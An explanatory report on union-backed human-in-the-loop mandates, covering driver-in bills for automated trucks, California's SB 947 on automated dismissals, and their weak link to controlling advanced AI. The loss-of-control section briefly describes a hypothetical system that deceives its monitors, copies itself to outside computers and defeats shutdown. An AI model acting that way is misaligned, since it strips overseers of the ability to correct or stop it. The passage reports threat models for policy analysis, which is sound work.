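# Union-backed human-in-the-loop requirements and the control of advanced AI

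## What are these mandates, and what could they have to do with losing control of AI?

Human-in-the-loop mandates are laws and contract clauses that forbid an automated system from acting, or from making a final decision, unless a person takes part. American unions have asked legislatures and employers for many of them, including rules that require a driver aboard self-driving trucks, require a person to investigate before software can cause someone to lose a job, and let nurses reject a program's recommendations about patients. The unions' reasons are mostly about work, but the rules are also supposed to keep people in charge of machines, which researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI want too. It's unclear whether the two groups mean the same thing by this, or whether a rule for hospitals or trucking companies would help control the most capable AI models.

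The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of what was then a bill on automated discipline and dismissal, uses the case of a contractor named Ibrahim Diallo to explain the purpose of one such rule. Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract in Los Angeles when his key card stopped working, according to the BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018). His manager promised him a new one. Then he was logged out of his work system, and a colleague saw the word "Inactive" beside his name. After lunch his recruiter told him that an email had announced the end of his contract. The next day he was locked out of everything except one Linux machine, and two people came to his desk with emailed instructions to walk him out of the building. Neither his manager nor the director could stop it.

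The firm took three weeks to find the cause. Diallo's original manager, whom the company had laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The system treated Diallo as a former employee and sent out a series of orders to disable his key card, alert security, disable his Windows account, and so on, with each completed order triggering the next. None of these orders could turn the card back on. When Diallo returned, he had lost three weeks' pay and his colleagues had become distant, and he decided to take another job.

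People took part in Diallo's dismissal from start to finish. Someone read the email, and someone walked him to the door, but they had no authority to halt the process and no way to find out why it was happening. A rule that merely requires a human somewhere in the process would have changed nothing for him.

The case also fits awkwardly into a debate about AI. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* argues that the trouble came from the absence of AI, because a manager forgot a form and simple automation with no understanding of the situation carried out the dismissal. It is doubtful that the software was even an automated decision system (ADS) under California law. That term covers software built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, which helps or replaces a person's judgment and materially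 affects people. The definition excludes databases, and it may well exclude a program that works down a checklist after someone fails to tick a box. Still, the case clearly shows that an organisation can hand a decision to a machine and discover only afterwards that nobody kept a way to override it.

### What the rules require

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management in the usual way, as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate some or all of the tasks that human managers used to do. The California committee's examples include automated delivery routes at UPS and Amazon, software that schedules shop staff, and a hiring product that scores applicants on their tone of voice and choice of words. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* draws on a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain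 and the United States. Such tools were already widely used in most of these countries, though tools that evaluate workers were very common only in the United States. Managers thought the tools improved their decisions but complained that it was unclear who was accountable for them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It reserves "human in the loop" for arrangements in which people keep the authority to decide, because they review and approve an action before the system carries it out. A human *on* the loop watches an automated process and can step in, but the process doesn't wait for approval.

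American legislation uses the phrase much more loosely. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Mishal Khan (2026) surveyed the provisions in state and federal bills and found that they variously require "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement", or a human who is the "final" decision-maker. She sorted the provisions into four types.

Simple human review is the least demanding mandate. Virginia's HB 1642, which became law in 2025, bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", a requirement that a glance at a screen might satisfy. Khan describes even weaker provisions, including bills under which even a cursory human review of, say, a healthcare document exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI.

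Worker-in-command provisions give workers an override right, the power to reject or change what a system produces. For example, the federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let healthcare workers override a clinical decision system whenever they judged that the patient's interest required it.

Khan's next type gives human evaluation more weight by requiring the reviewer to do some work. Washington's SB 5956, a 2026 bill, would bar schools from disciplining students based on an algorithm's prediction or score unless a person had investigated independently and considered the context. SB 947, the California bill that mentioned Diallo, applies a similar idea to employment.

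The remaining type of mandate reserves tasks for people. According to Khan, Illinois's SB 3702 lists parts of nursing that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and decisions about triage or discharge. Such a ban is not strictly a human-in-the-loop requirement, because the AI does no work for a person to check.

These differences matter a good deal for control. An override right protects a nurse who disagrees with the software, but it does little if she has no time to form her own view. A duty to investigate forces the reviewer to look, though it costs more. Khan warns that businesses can tell the public that a human is somewhere in the process while pushing workers into merely monitoring it, which would change their role from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop".

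### Why unions ask for them

Unions have explicitly demanded human oversight of AI, though Khan notes that they did not put forward many of these bills themselves, and that professional associations, civil society organisations and consumer groups often support them as well. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, with nearly 15 million members, launched an agenda on AI in October 2025, as Axios reported in *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). The federation calls for human review of automated decisions, a right to appeal AI-driven decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, and a right to override AI on professional judgment without retaliation.

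The federation's reasons include the high error rates of AI systems, including large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the risk that a secret algorithm will discriminate. The federation says override rights matter most where safety or life is at stake. It also wants AI to improve jobs rather than "jettison millions of workers". Someone could accept the reasons about error and safety without caring about employment, or the reverse.

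None of the AFL-CIO's eight principles concerns AI systems that escape human control. The threats to democracy they list are misinformation, deepfakes and violations of civil rights. A few of the federation's demands would affect the people who build AI. It wants publicly funded research to involve workers, systems to be tested before and during use, and companies to be legally liable when their systems cause harm. Its president, Liz Shuler, has gone further in speeches, and in April 2026 she called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Her criticism sounds a lot like what AI safety researchers say, but it doesn't include a proposal for how to slow the race.

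A wider sample gives much the same picture. Mishal Khan and Kung Feng read 19 statements on AI from 17 unions and worker organisations for a UC Berkeley Labor Center study, which they summarise in *An alternative vision for the future of tech and work*. The statements ask for basic limits on harmful uses, a say for workers in whether and how employers adopt technology, and AI that assists people instead of replacing essential human tasks. Many also raise concerns beyond the workplace, about inequality, the environment and democratic participation. None of the 19 calls for an outright ban on AI, which suggests that organised labour is bargaining over the terms of its use rather than trying to stop it.

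### What losing control would mean

Diallo's managers lost control of a dismissal for three weeks and then got it back. Researchers who write about loss of control usually mean something far worse. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

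*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Many ordinary malfunctions might meet that definition. The stricter definition is more useful here because the reasons for a hospital to check its software are clear without a theory of catastrophe.

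Such a loss could be sudden. A capable system might deceive the people who monitor it, copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't run, and defeat attempts to shut it down. The loss could also be gradual, even if no system rebelled. Companies and governments would hand over one decision after another, because their competitors were doing so and the systems usually worked, until people could no longer take the decisions back. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes people losing control through drift, dependency and their displacement from the systems that run collective life, a worry close to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

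Bengio and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily for important decisions. The two differ in cause rather than speed. Passive loss would presumably be slow, but active loss need not be quick, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual emergence as the most likely course in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both causes in its definition.

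Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must be inclined to use them that way, and people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. A human-in-the-loop mandate can alter the opportunity, but not a model's capabilities or inclinations. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take. If an engineer must approve each command that an AI sends to a power grid, the AI has fewer permissions. This is the most direct connection between the unions' rules and the literature on loss of control.

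Nearly all of these rules, though, concern deployment, meaning the use of AI by employers, customers and the public. Frontier development, in which companies train, test and internally use the most capable models they build, is a separate activity. Bengio and colleagues count AI research itself among the sensitive places where a company might deploy AI. A nurse's right to override an AI system would not help to stop a model from escaping its developer's control during internal use.

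### Three claims that need separate tests

The argument that these mandates help people keep control of advanced AI bundles together three claims, about error, speed and power.

The claim about error is that the human catches the machine's mistakes. To do that, the reviewer needs time, relevant information, enough skill to judge and the authority to say no. She must also resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. A reviewer who manages all this with an ordinary triage program still might not catch an AI system that was concealing what it did, because the triage program does not conceal its errors. Her success with triage is therefore only weak evidence about whether human review could prevent a sudden loss of control.

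The claim about speed is that the requirement slows AI down. A company that must pay a reviewer or a driver saves less by automating, so it may automate later or not at all. Bengio and colleagues mention slower deployment as a possible remedy in their discussion of jobs, but its purpose there is to give workers time to adapt. Slower adoption would help with control only if it also slowed AI developers, perhaps through lower revenue or weaker investment, and if researchers or governments used the extra time well, and either step could fail.

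The claim about power is that the requirement keeps human cooperation necessary. An employer who cannot legally operate without drivers or nurses has to keep them willing to work, and people whose work is necessary can refuse, strike or report what they see. This applies mainly to gradual loss of control. It doesn't depend on workers' skill at spotting errors, but it depends heavily on the law, which would have to survive after employers no longer had a technical need for the workers.

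Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors, but she still costs money and takes time, so she may slow adoption a little, and if the law requires her approval, she can still stop the company from proceeding by refusing to work. A single excellent reviewer with good tools who checks ten thousand decisions a day may catch most of the serious mistakes without slowing anything, and the company could quickly replace her. The effects can also conflict, since making review quick and cheap removes much of the delay and many of the jobs. Even if review delayed AI adoption in every hospital in the country, it might not delay the training of the next frontier model.

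## Does requiring a driver in an automated truck keep a person in control of it?

Driver-in bills, which require a qualified person aboard a vehicle while an automated system drives it, are the most literal version of keeping a human in charge. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026) is a typical example. It would have prohibited the use of an automated driving system on a highway in any commercial vehicle rated at 26,001 pounds or more unless a person with the right commercial licence was in the cab. That person had to monitor the truck's performance, be ready to intervene, and do so if necessary to prevent illegal or unsafe driving.

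If the truck carried hazardous materials, the person would have had to sit in the driver's seat. With any other load, the person could have sat elsewhere in the cab, but the bill didn't explain how someone in the passenger seat would take over a truck at highway speed. The penalty would have been $1,000 for a first conviction and doubled for each one after that, with a $150 surcharge every time. The rule would have expired in September 2031, after the head of the state patrol had reported on its effect on highway safety.

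In Bengio and colleagues' terms, this person is on the loop rather than in it, because the truck brakes and changes lanes without waiting for her approval. She can override it, but the bill didn't require a camera to check that she was watching the road, or a warning early enough for her to react. The duty to be present is much easier to enforce than the duty to monitor, because a police officer at the roadside can easily see whether someone is in the cab but not whether she was paying attention ten minutes earlier.

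### Four vetoes, and the places that did require a driver

Legislators in California and Colorado each twice passed a bill requiring a driver in automated trucks, by large majorities, and each state's governor vetoed it both times. The California votes below appear in Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* and in Land Line, a magazine for truckers. The Colorado votes are from the Colorado General Assembly's records, *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025) and *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026).

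| Bill | Vehicles covered | Lower house | Senate | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | More than 10,000 lb | 69–4 | 36–2 | 22 September 2023 |
| California AB 2286 | 10,000 lb or more | 70–1 | 31–3 | 27 September 2024 |
| Colorado HB25-1122 | Commercial vehicles, except light-duty ones | 55–9 | 27–8 | 29 May 2025 |
| Colorado HB26-1286 | 26,001 lb or more | 59–4 | 27–8 | 28 May 2026 |

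Governor Gavin Newsom of California thought the 2023 bill was unnecessary because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could already regulate these trucks and suspend permits. A year later, in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles, while California was the only state that actively prohibited them. That prohibition was a DMV rule, so neither bill would have removed any driverless trucks from California's roads when it passed. The bills would have bound the DMV once it lifted its ban.

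In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis wrote in 2025 that the bill could "undermine innovation" in technology that might make roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. He made a similar case in his 2026 letter and called driver error the leading cause of accidents. KUNC's *Gov. Polis vetoes first bills of the Colorado session* (2026) reports that he had also offered a compromise that would require a person aboard only if a vehicle was oversized, overweight or carrying hazardous materials. He and the sponsors couldn't agree on it.

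Kentucky did enact a driver requirement. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 7* (2024) opened the state's highways to fully autonomous vehicles but required a credentialed human driver in any with a declared gross weight above 62,000 pounds until 31 July 2026. The governor vetoed the bill and the legislature overrode him, according to WDRB, a Louisville television station. The driver had to "monitor the performance of the vehicle and intervene if necessary", almost the same duties as in Colorado's bill. A proposal before the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) would have extended the requirement to 2031. The requirement has lapsed unless legislators adopted that or another extension.

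In a letter to state senators opposing the Colorado bill, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) claimed that no state that authorised deployment required a human observer to stay in the vehicle. The association seems to have overlooked Kentucky, where such a requirement for the heaviest trucks still had more than two months to run.

Washington, D.C., currently has a stricter rule for its testing phase. Companies may test autonomous vehicles there only with a human safety driver behind the wheel, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). A pending bill would allow driverless testing and then a limited passenger service, with at most 800 vehicles in the city. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that bills requiring a driver in the vehicle failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland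 and Texas in 2025, and that one stalled in Alaska's Senate after the state's House passed it unanimously.

### California requires a driver at first

In April 2026 the California DMV lifted its ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. Under the new rules, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. A heavy truck must complete 500,000 miles in each phase, ten times the distance for a light vehicle. Up to 400,000 of the total million miles may come from other jurisdictions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

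California therefore has its own temporary rule requiring a driver in automated trucks. Jenkins noted that when the trucking company Kodiak announced its permit in August 2026, it could test only with a safety driver on board.

A million miles should reveal frequent faults, but it can show very little about fatal crashes, because human driving in the United States results in only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that. California requires less than half a percent of that distance, so its decision to allow trucks without a driver must rest mostly on the safety case, which the manufacturer writes.

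Teamsters California, part of the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV in August 2026 to have the new rules rescinded. Its main legal claim is procedural. State agencies must do a full economic assessment of any rule whose costs or benefits exceed $50 million in one year, and the union's lawyer put the cost of this one at over $280 million in the first year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*. A win would presumably restore the old ban, but it would not put a driver in any truck. Under that ban, heavy trucks were ineligible even for testing, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

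Newsom did sign a law about human help for driverless vehicles, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, but the people it requires are outside the vehicle. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes the law's requirements, most of which take effect in July 2028. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. When a vehicle crashes, blocks traffic or gets stuck, the company must send technicians who can move it by hand or tow it. A city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

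SB 1246 doesn't require anyone to watch an individual vehicle constantly. One remote worker can serve many vehicles, and a technician may arrive well after the trouble starts. This is weaker supervision than a competent driver in the cab would provide, but it costs less and leaves driverless operation legal.

### What a federal law might have displaced

The most developed federal proposal is the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to fund roads and transit for five years. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) summarise its rules for automated trucks and buses in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite their headline, only the House transportation committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2.

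It contained a narrow driver-in rule. Any automated commercial vehicle that carried placarded hazardous materials or mainly transported children would need a human operator aboard. Level 3 vehicles, which can drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, would also need someone in the driver's seat. At Levels 4 and 5 the system handles emergencies itself, so an ordinary freight truck could run with no one aboard. The rule is close to what Polis had offered in Colorado.

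Preemption, the displacement of state rules by federal law, could have mattered more to the unions. Rep. Vince Fong of California wrote the trucking provisions, and his office described them as a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers at Levels 4 and 5. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) describes a less sweeping text, which would have clarified that an existing power of the Department of Transportation extends to automated vehicles. Under that power, the department can set aside a state safety rule that is stricter than a federal one only if the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. Companies can't use this provision to challenge a state rule in court and have to wait for the department to act, which it has seldom done.

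A law like Colorado's would be an obvious target for this power once a federal standard allowed trucks to run without drivers. The department would still have to justify its decision. Courts deferred to the department's reading of the law when they upheld the best-known use of the power, against California's meal and rest break rules for truckers, but they no longer defer to agencies in this way.

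None of this has become law. The full House has not debated or voted on the bill and probably won't before the new Congress begins in January 2027, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. The Democrat likely to lead the committee wants to use the bill as the starting point for the next one, so the language may well return.

### What a passive monitor misses

The best-known failure of a human monitor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber's safety driver was behind the wheel and had working brakes and steering. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

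The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber relied on the driver to brake in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

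The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had done little to counter the complacency that sets in when a person watches a machine that usually works. This complacency is closely related to automation bias. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed its footage of drivers.

The human in the Tempe car had nearly everything that a bill requiring a driver would provide. She was in the driver's seat and could override the automated system by pressing a pedal, but she wasn't paying attention. Colorado's bill required drivers to pay attention but included no measures to keep them attentive. A better bill could require cameras that detect when the driver looks away, shorter shifts or a second person, though each would add to the cost.

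One crash does not show that safety drivers are useless. When a driver takes over in time, there is no fatality to investigate, and the companies use safety drivers during testing. But the value of safety drivers probably declines as the system improves. A driver who has to correct the truck every ten miles has good reason to stay alert, but one who has not touched the wheel for a month will find it hard to stay ready for a failure that might never come. A permanent requirement would still apply when monitoring is most tedious and least often needed.

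### What the crash data can settle

The industry argues that automated vehicles are safe partly by comparing them with human drivers, who kill far more people in total. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told Colorado's senators that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that automated systems do not text, drink or fall asleep. Those differences are a reason to expect fewer crashes of certain kinds, but they do not show how often automated vehicles crash overall.

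There are real comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the method is public and the study was peer-reviewed. The data run only to January 2025 and cover cars, mostly on city streets.

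There is much less evidence on trucks. According to industry representatives in the Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act*, autonomous vehicles have driven more than 360 million miles on American public roads, two and a half times the figure of a year before. That total combines all companies and doesn't include a crash rate. Waymo's results can't substitute for truck data, because a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and does far more damage in a collision.

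Supporters of a bill requiring a driver in automated trucks need to show that an automated truck with a human monitor is safer than the same truck without one. Even excellent data comparing driverless trucks with ordinary human drivers would not test that. The state patrol and transportation department both testified against Colorado's 2026 bill, while the Teamsters and the Colorado AFL-CIO testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026).

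### When the whole fleet stops

The unions' argument that automated vehicles can't cope when something goes wrong is stronger than the claim that drivers will notice what the sensors miss. "Any time anything goes wrong at all, the system completely fails," said Peter Finn, co-chair of Teamsters California, according to the Los Angeles Times. He pointed to driverless cars that blocked emergency crews and to a San Francisco blackout that left Waymo taxis stuck in the road.

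Finn exaggerates, but federal regulators share part of his concern. Legal 500 reports that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

These failures are different from the one in Tempe. A driver who has stopped paying attention may be no use in the final second before a collision, but she can move a stationary truck when a firefighter bangs on the door. She also helps with failures that affect every vehicle at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and 20 remote workers, and freeing a stopped vehicle takes five minutes. Twenty workers are enough on most days, but if a blackout stops the entire fleet, each worker must free 50 vehicles, and the last one waits more than four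 hours. With a driver in each vehicle, all 1,000 could start moving at about the same time.

SB 1246 is meant to provide some of this benefit without drivers. Companies will need enough communications capacity for their maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and they must deploy technicians wherever they can't recover vehicles remotely. Most of the requirements don't start until 2028, so we don't yet know whether they will work in a big emergency. San Francisco's stalled taxis are only indirect evidence about freight trucks, which spend most of their time on highways. A truck stopped in a highway traffic lane could be more dangerous than a stalled taxi, though it may block fewer ambulances.

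### Supervision, or a bar on driverless trucks?

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether requiring a driver amounts to banning automated trucks. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who sponsored both California bills, maintained that requiring a human operator does not stop anyone from testing and deploying the trucks, Land Line reported. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said Colorado's version would "effectively prohibit" them.

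Aguiar-Curry is right about the automation, since a company could still fit the software and might prevent some crashes with it. But the association is right about the business, because the point of a driverless truck is to move freight without paying someone to sit in it. Jenkins cites a University of Illinois estimate that driverless trucks could cut transportation costs by 35%, and much of that saving would disappear if the driver stayed. Companies would also lose the chance to run trucks around the clock. Federal rules limit truckers to 11 hours of driving before they take ten hours off, and the BUILD Act would have counted time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time, as Peters and colleagues explain.

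A law that requires a licensed person in the cab who can take over would completely ban some truck designs. Humble Robotics, a San Francisco company, is building freight trucks with no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, according to the Los Angeles Times. Putting a licensed driver on board would not make these trucks comply.

A much smaller requirement for human hands has already held the industry back. Federal regulations required truckers who stopped on a highway to put warning triangles on the road, which a truck without a driver can't do. In October 2026 regulators let automated trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead, until October 2031, and Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) called this the removal of a key roadblock. Aurora, one of the main developers, plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. The 2030 figure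 is a company's goal, but a national law requiring a driver in every truck would rule it out, however well the drivers paid attention.

Requiring a driver in the truck both prevents driverless operation and provides some supervision, but it is far more dependable for the first purpose. Preventing driverless operation only requires someone to be in the cab, while supervision also requires that person to notice a rare fault within seconds. Drivers are much more reliable at dealing with a truck that has already stopped. On the claims about error, speed and power, the rule gives limited help with error, would clearly slow the spread of driverless trucks, and would keep trucking companies dependent on people who can refuse to work. However, it gives those people no say over how the company trains its driving system or what it installs across the fleet.

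Polis's compromise would have required a driver only for hazardous or oversized loads, leaving the rest to remote staff and technicians. Someone who mainly wants supervision could accept that, since crashes involving those loads would do the most harm, but someone who wants freight companies to keep needing drivers would have to reject it, since most trucks carry neither kind of load.

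## What must a person do before an algorithm's output can cost someone their job?

Someone who reviews an automated dismissal has no physical work to do, unlike a truck driver, who can still deal with a breakdown even if he has stopped watching the road. The reviewer is useful only if she looks at evidence the software missed and has the authority to act on it, so the rule's value depends heavily on exactly what it requires her to do.

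Governor Newsom signed California's rule, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from July 2027. It is the first law of its kind in the country, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). McNerney wrote the bill and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. Newsom had vetoed their earlier bill, SB 7, the year before. SB 947 started out much tougher than the version he signed.

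### How the rule changed

The table compares three texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), the March 2026 version of SB 947 that the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement analysed, and SB 947 as Newsom signed it. "Deactivation" means cutting a gig worker off from the app she uses to get work.

| | SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947, signed September 2026 |
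|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions subject to review | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |
| What triggers review | Employer relies "primarily" on the system's output | Output helps to "assist" the decision | Employer relies "primarily" on the output |
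| What the reviewer must do | Review the output, and compile and review other relevant information, if any | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No stated consequence | Employer may not use the output | Employer may not use the output |
| Notice | Before use, to job applicants, and after a decision that relied primarily on the system | After any decision that the system assisted | After a decision that relied primarily on the system |
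| Access to data | Copy of the worker's last 12 months of data | The same copy, plus the system's inputs and output, the supporting evidence, the vendor's name and any impact assessment | A "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's data |
| Who can sue | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Also the worker or her union | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 | $500 per violation |

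All three texts forbid employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system (ADS) for the decisions they cover. The dispute was about what should happen when a person takes part but relies mostly on the software.

Newsom's veto of SB 7 had little to do with human review. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in June 2026, he objected to requiring notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to banning the use of customer ratings as an ADS's main input. He also wanted to see how new privacy regulations worked first. McNerney left the pre-use notices out of the new bill and later removed the ban on relying on ratings.

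Employers wanted further changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained to the Senate labor committee that the March bill would require a full investigation whether an ADS informed 1% or 99% of a decision. They also opposed its coverage of contractors, its private lawsuits, its disclosure of raw data and vendors' names, and its ban on software that predicts workers' behaviour. By the time Newsom signed the bill, all of these provisions had been removed or narrowed. However, the signed law bars employers from using an output that the reviewer can't corroborate, a restriction that SB 7 did not include.

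The removal of contractors from the bill's coverage matters most to the people the union federation had used as examples. In arguing for the bill, the federation described drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery app, who could lose their work through an automated process with little chance to appeal. The Senate labor committee repeated this argument and noted that these drivers are independent contractors. The signed law won't help them unless they can establish that they are really employees. Diallo was also a contractor and would need to show that either the firm or the agency that placed him was his employer.

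Uber and Lyft drivers already have some protection under other laws. Both companies told the committee that Proposition 22, which California voters approved, guarantees deactivated drivers an appeals process. They also pointed to AB 1340, a 2025 law that lets rideshare drivers unionise and requires negotiations over deactivations. This is a reasonable argument against a second set of rules for rideshare drivers, but it doesn't apply to nurses or couriers who get work through other apps.

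Unions also lost something when an "or" in the bill became an "and". SB 7 would have prohibited employers from using an ADS to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. In June the equivalent clause in SB 947 still covered employers who "predict *or* take adverse action", according to the Assembly privacy committee. The signed law covers those who "predict *and* take adverse action". On a plain reading, an employer may use software to predict who will join a union, as long as it doesn't punish anyone for it.

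One such product, Perceptryx, combines staff surveys and personnel data into a "Union Vulnerability Index" to identify groups or workplaces that might organise, according to the committee. Other labour laws may restrict what an employer does with the index. The June bill still included a broader ban on predicting workers' behaviour, which would have covered the prediction itself if the employer meant to use it in a decision about them.

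### Can the reviewer just look at the same data again?

Lawyers disagree about what the reviewer must do. The signed law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other supporting information, as the National Law Review (2026) correctly explains. The employment firm CDF Labor Law told employers in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that a manager would "need to review" evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That would be a serious investigation, but the law lists these only as examples of what supporting information "may include".

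The signed law lets a reviewer consider less evidence than SB 7 did, but it gives her conclusion more weight. SB 7 required the reviewer to compile any other relevant information. However, Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* pointed out that SB 7 didn't require her to overturn the system's result, and it didn't stop the employer from relying on that result anyway.

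An example from the National Law Review shows the effect of this choice. In it, software reads employees' timecards and flags someone for chronic absence. Suppose a warehouse worker has missed 14 shifts in ten weeks because she was on protected family leave. The software classifies her as chronically absent and recommends dismissal. Her employer plans to follow the recommendation and admits relying primarily on the software, so it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.

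If the reviewer opens the worker's personnel file, she finds the approved leave. The count of missed shifts is accurate but misleading, so the rule bars the employer from using the output to dismiss the worker. The rule has worked as its supporters hoped, before the worker lost any pay.

If the reviewer opens only the timecards, she may count the same 14 missing shifts and conclude that the software was right. She would then have reviewed the data behind the output, as the law permits, and still missed the error. She can catch it if the timecard system holds a code for protected leave that the software ignored, but not if the employer stores leave approvals in a separate file.

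A reviewer can sometimes catch an error using only the system's own data. The Assembly privacy committee cited a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. If the company kept the footage, a reviewer who watched it would see the other car and could correct the software's misreading. In the timecard case, the important fact may never have been in the data, in which case rereading it carefully would not help.

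A lawyer for the worker could reasonably reply that the law requires the reviewer to corroborate the *decision* to dismiss someone for chronic absence, and that a count of missed shifts doesn't show the absences were unjustified. The law also forbids employers to use an ADS to violate employment law, whatever evidence the reviewer consulted, and firing someone for taking protected leave is already illegal in California. But these arguments help the worker only after she has been dismissed and has complained, and the reviewer was supposed to prevent the dismissal.

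The law requires only that the reviewer be "a human", and doesn't require any training, a minimum amount of time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal. The reviewer might defer to the software even with a personnel file in front of her, and experiments on human reviewers give some reason to worry about that.

### Denying that the software mattered

An employer can avoid the review by claiming that it did not rely "primarily" on the system. Suppose the warehouse manager looks at the software's recommendation, recalls that the worker has often been away, and signs the dismissal. He says the software and his own judgement were both factors. If that is true, he did not have to corroborate anything, tell the worker that an ADS was involved or describe her data to her.

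This exemption is fine when an employer uses it honestly. A manager who has interviewed witnesses, read the worker's file and given the software's score little weight has done more than the law would have required of him. But from the outside he looks the same as a manager who followed the software and invented the rest afterwards, and the law doesn't define "primarily". Fisher Phillips had already complained that SB 7 offered no guidance on where relying "solely" on software ends and relying "primarily" on it begins. The boundary between "primarily" and "partly" is no clearer, and whether a person has to review the decision at all now depends on it.

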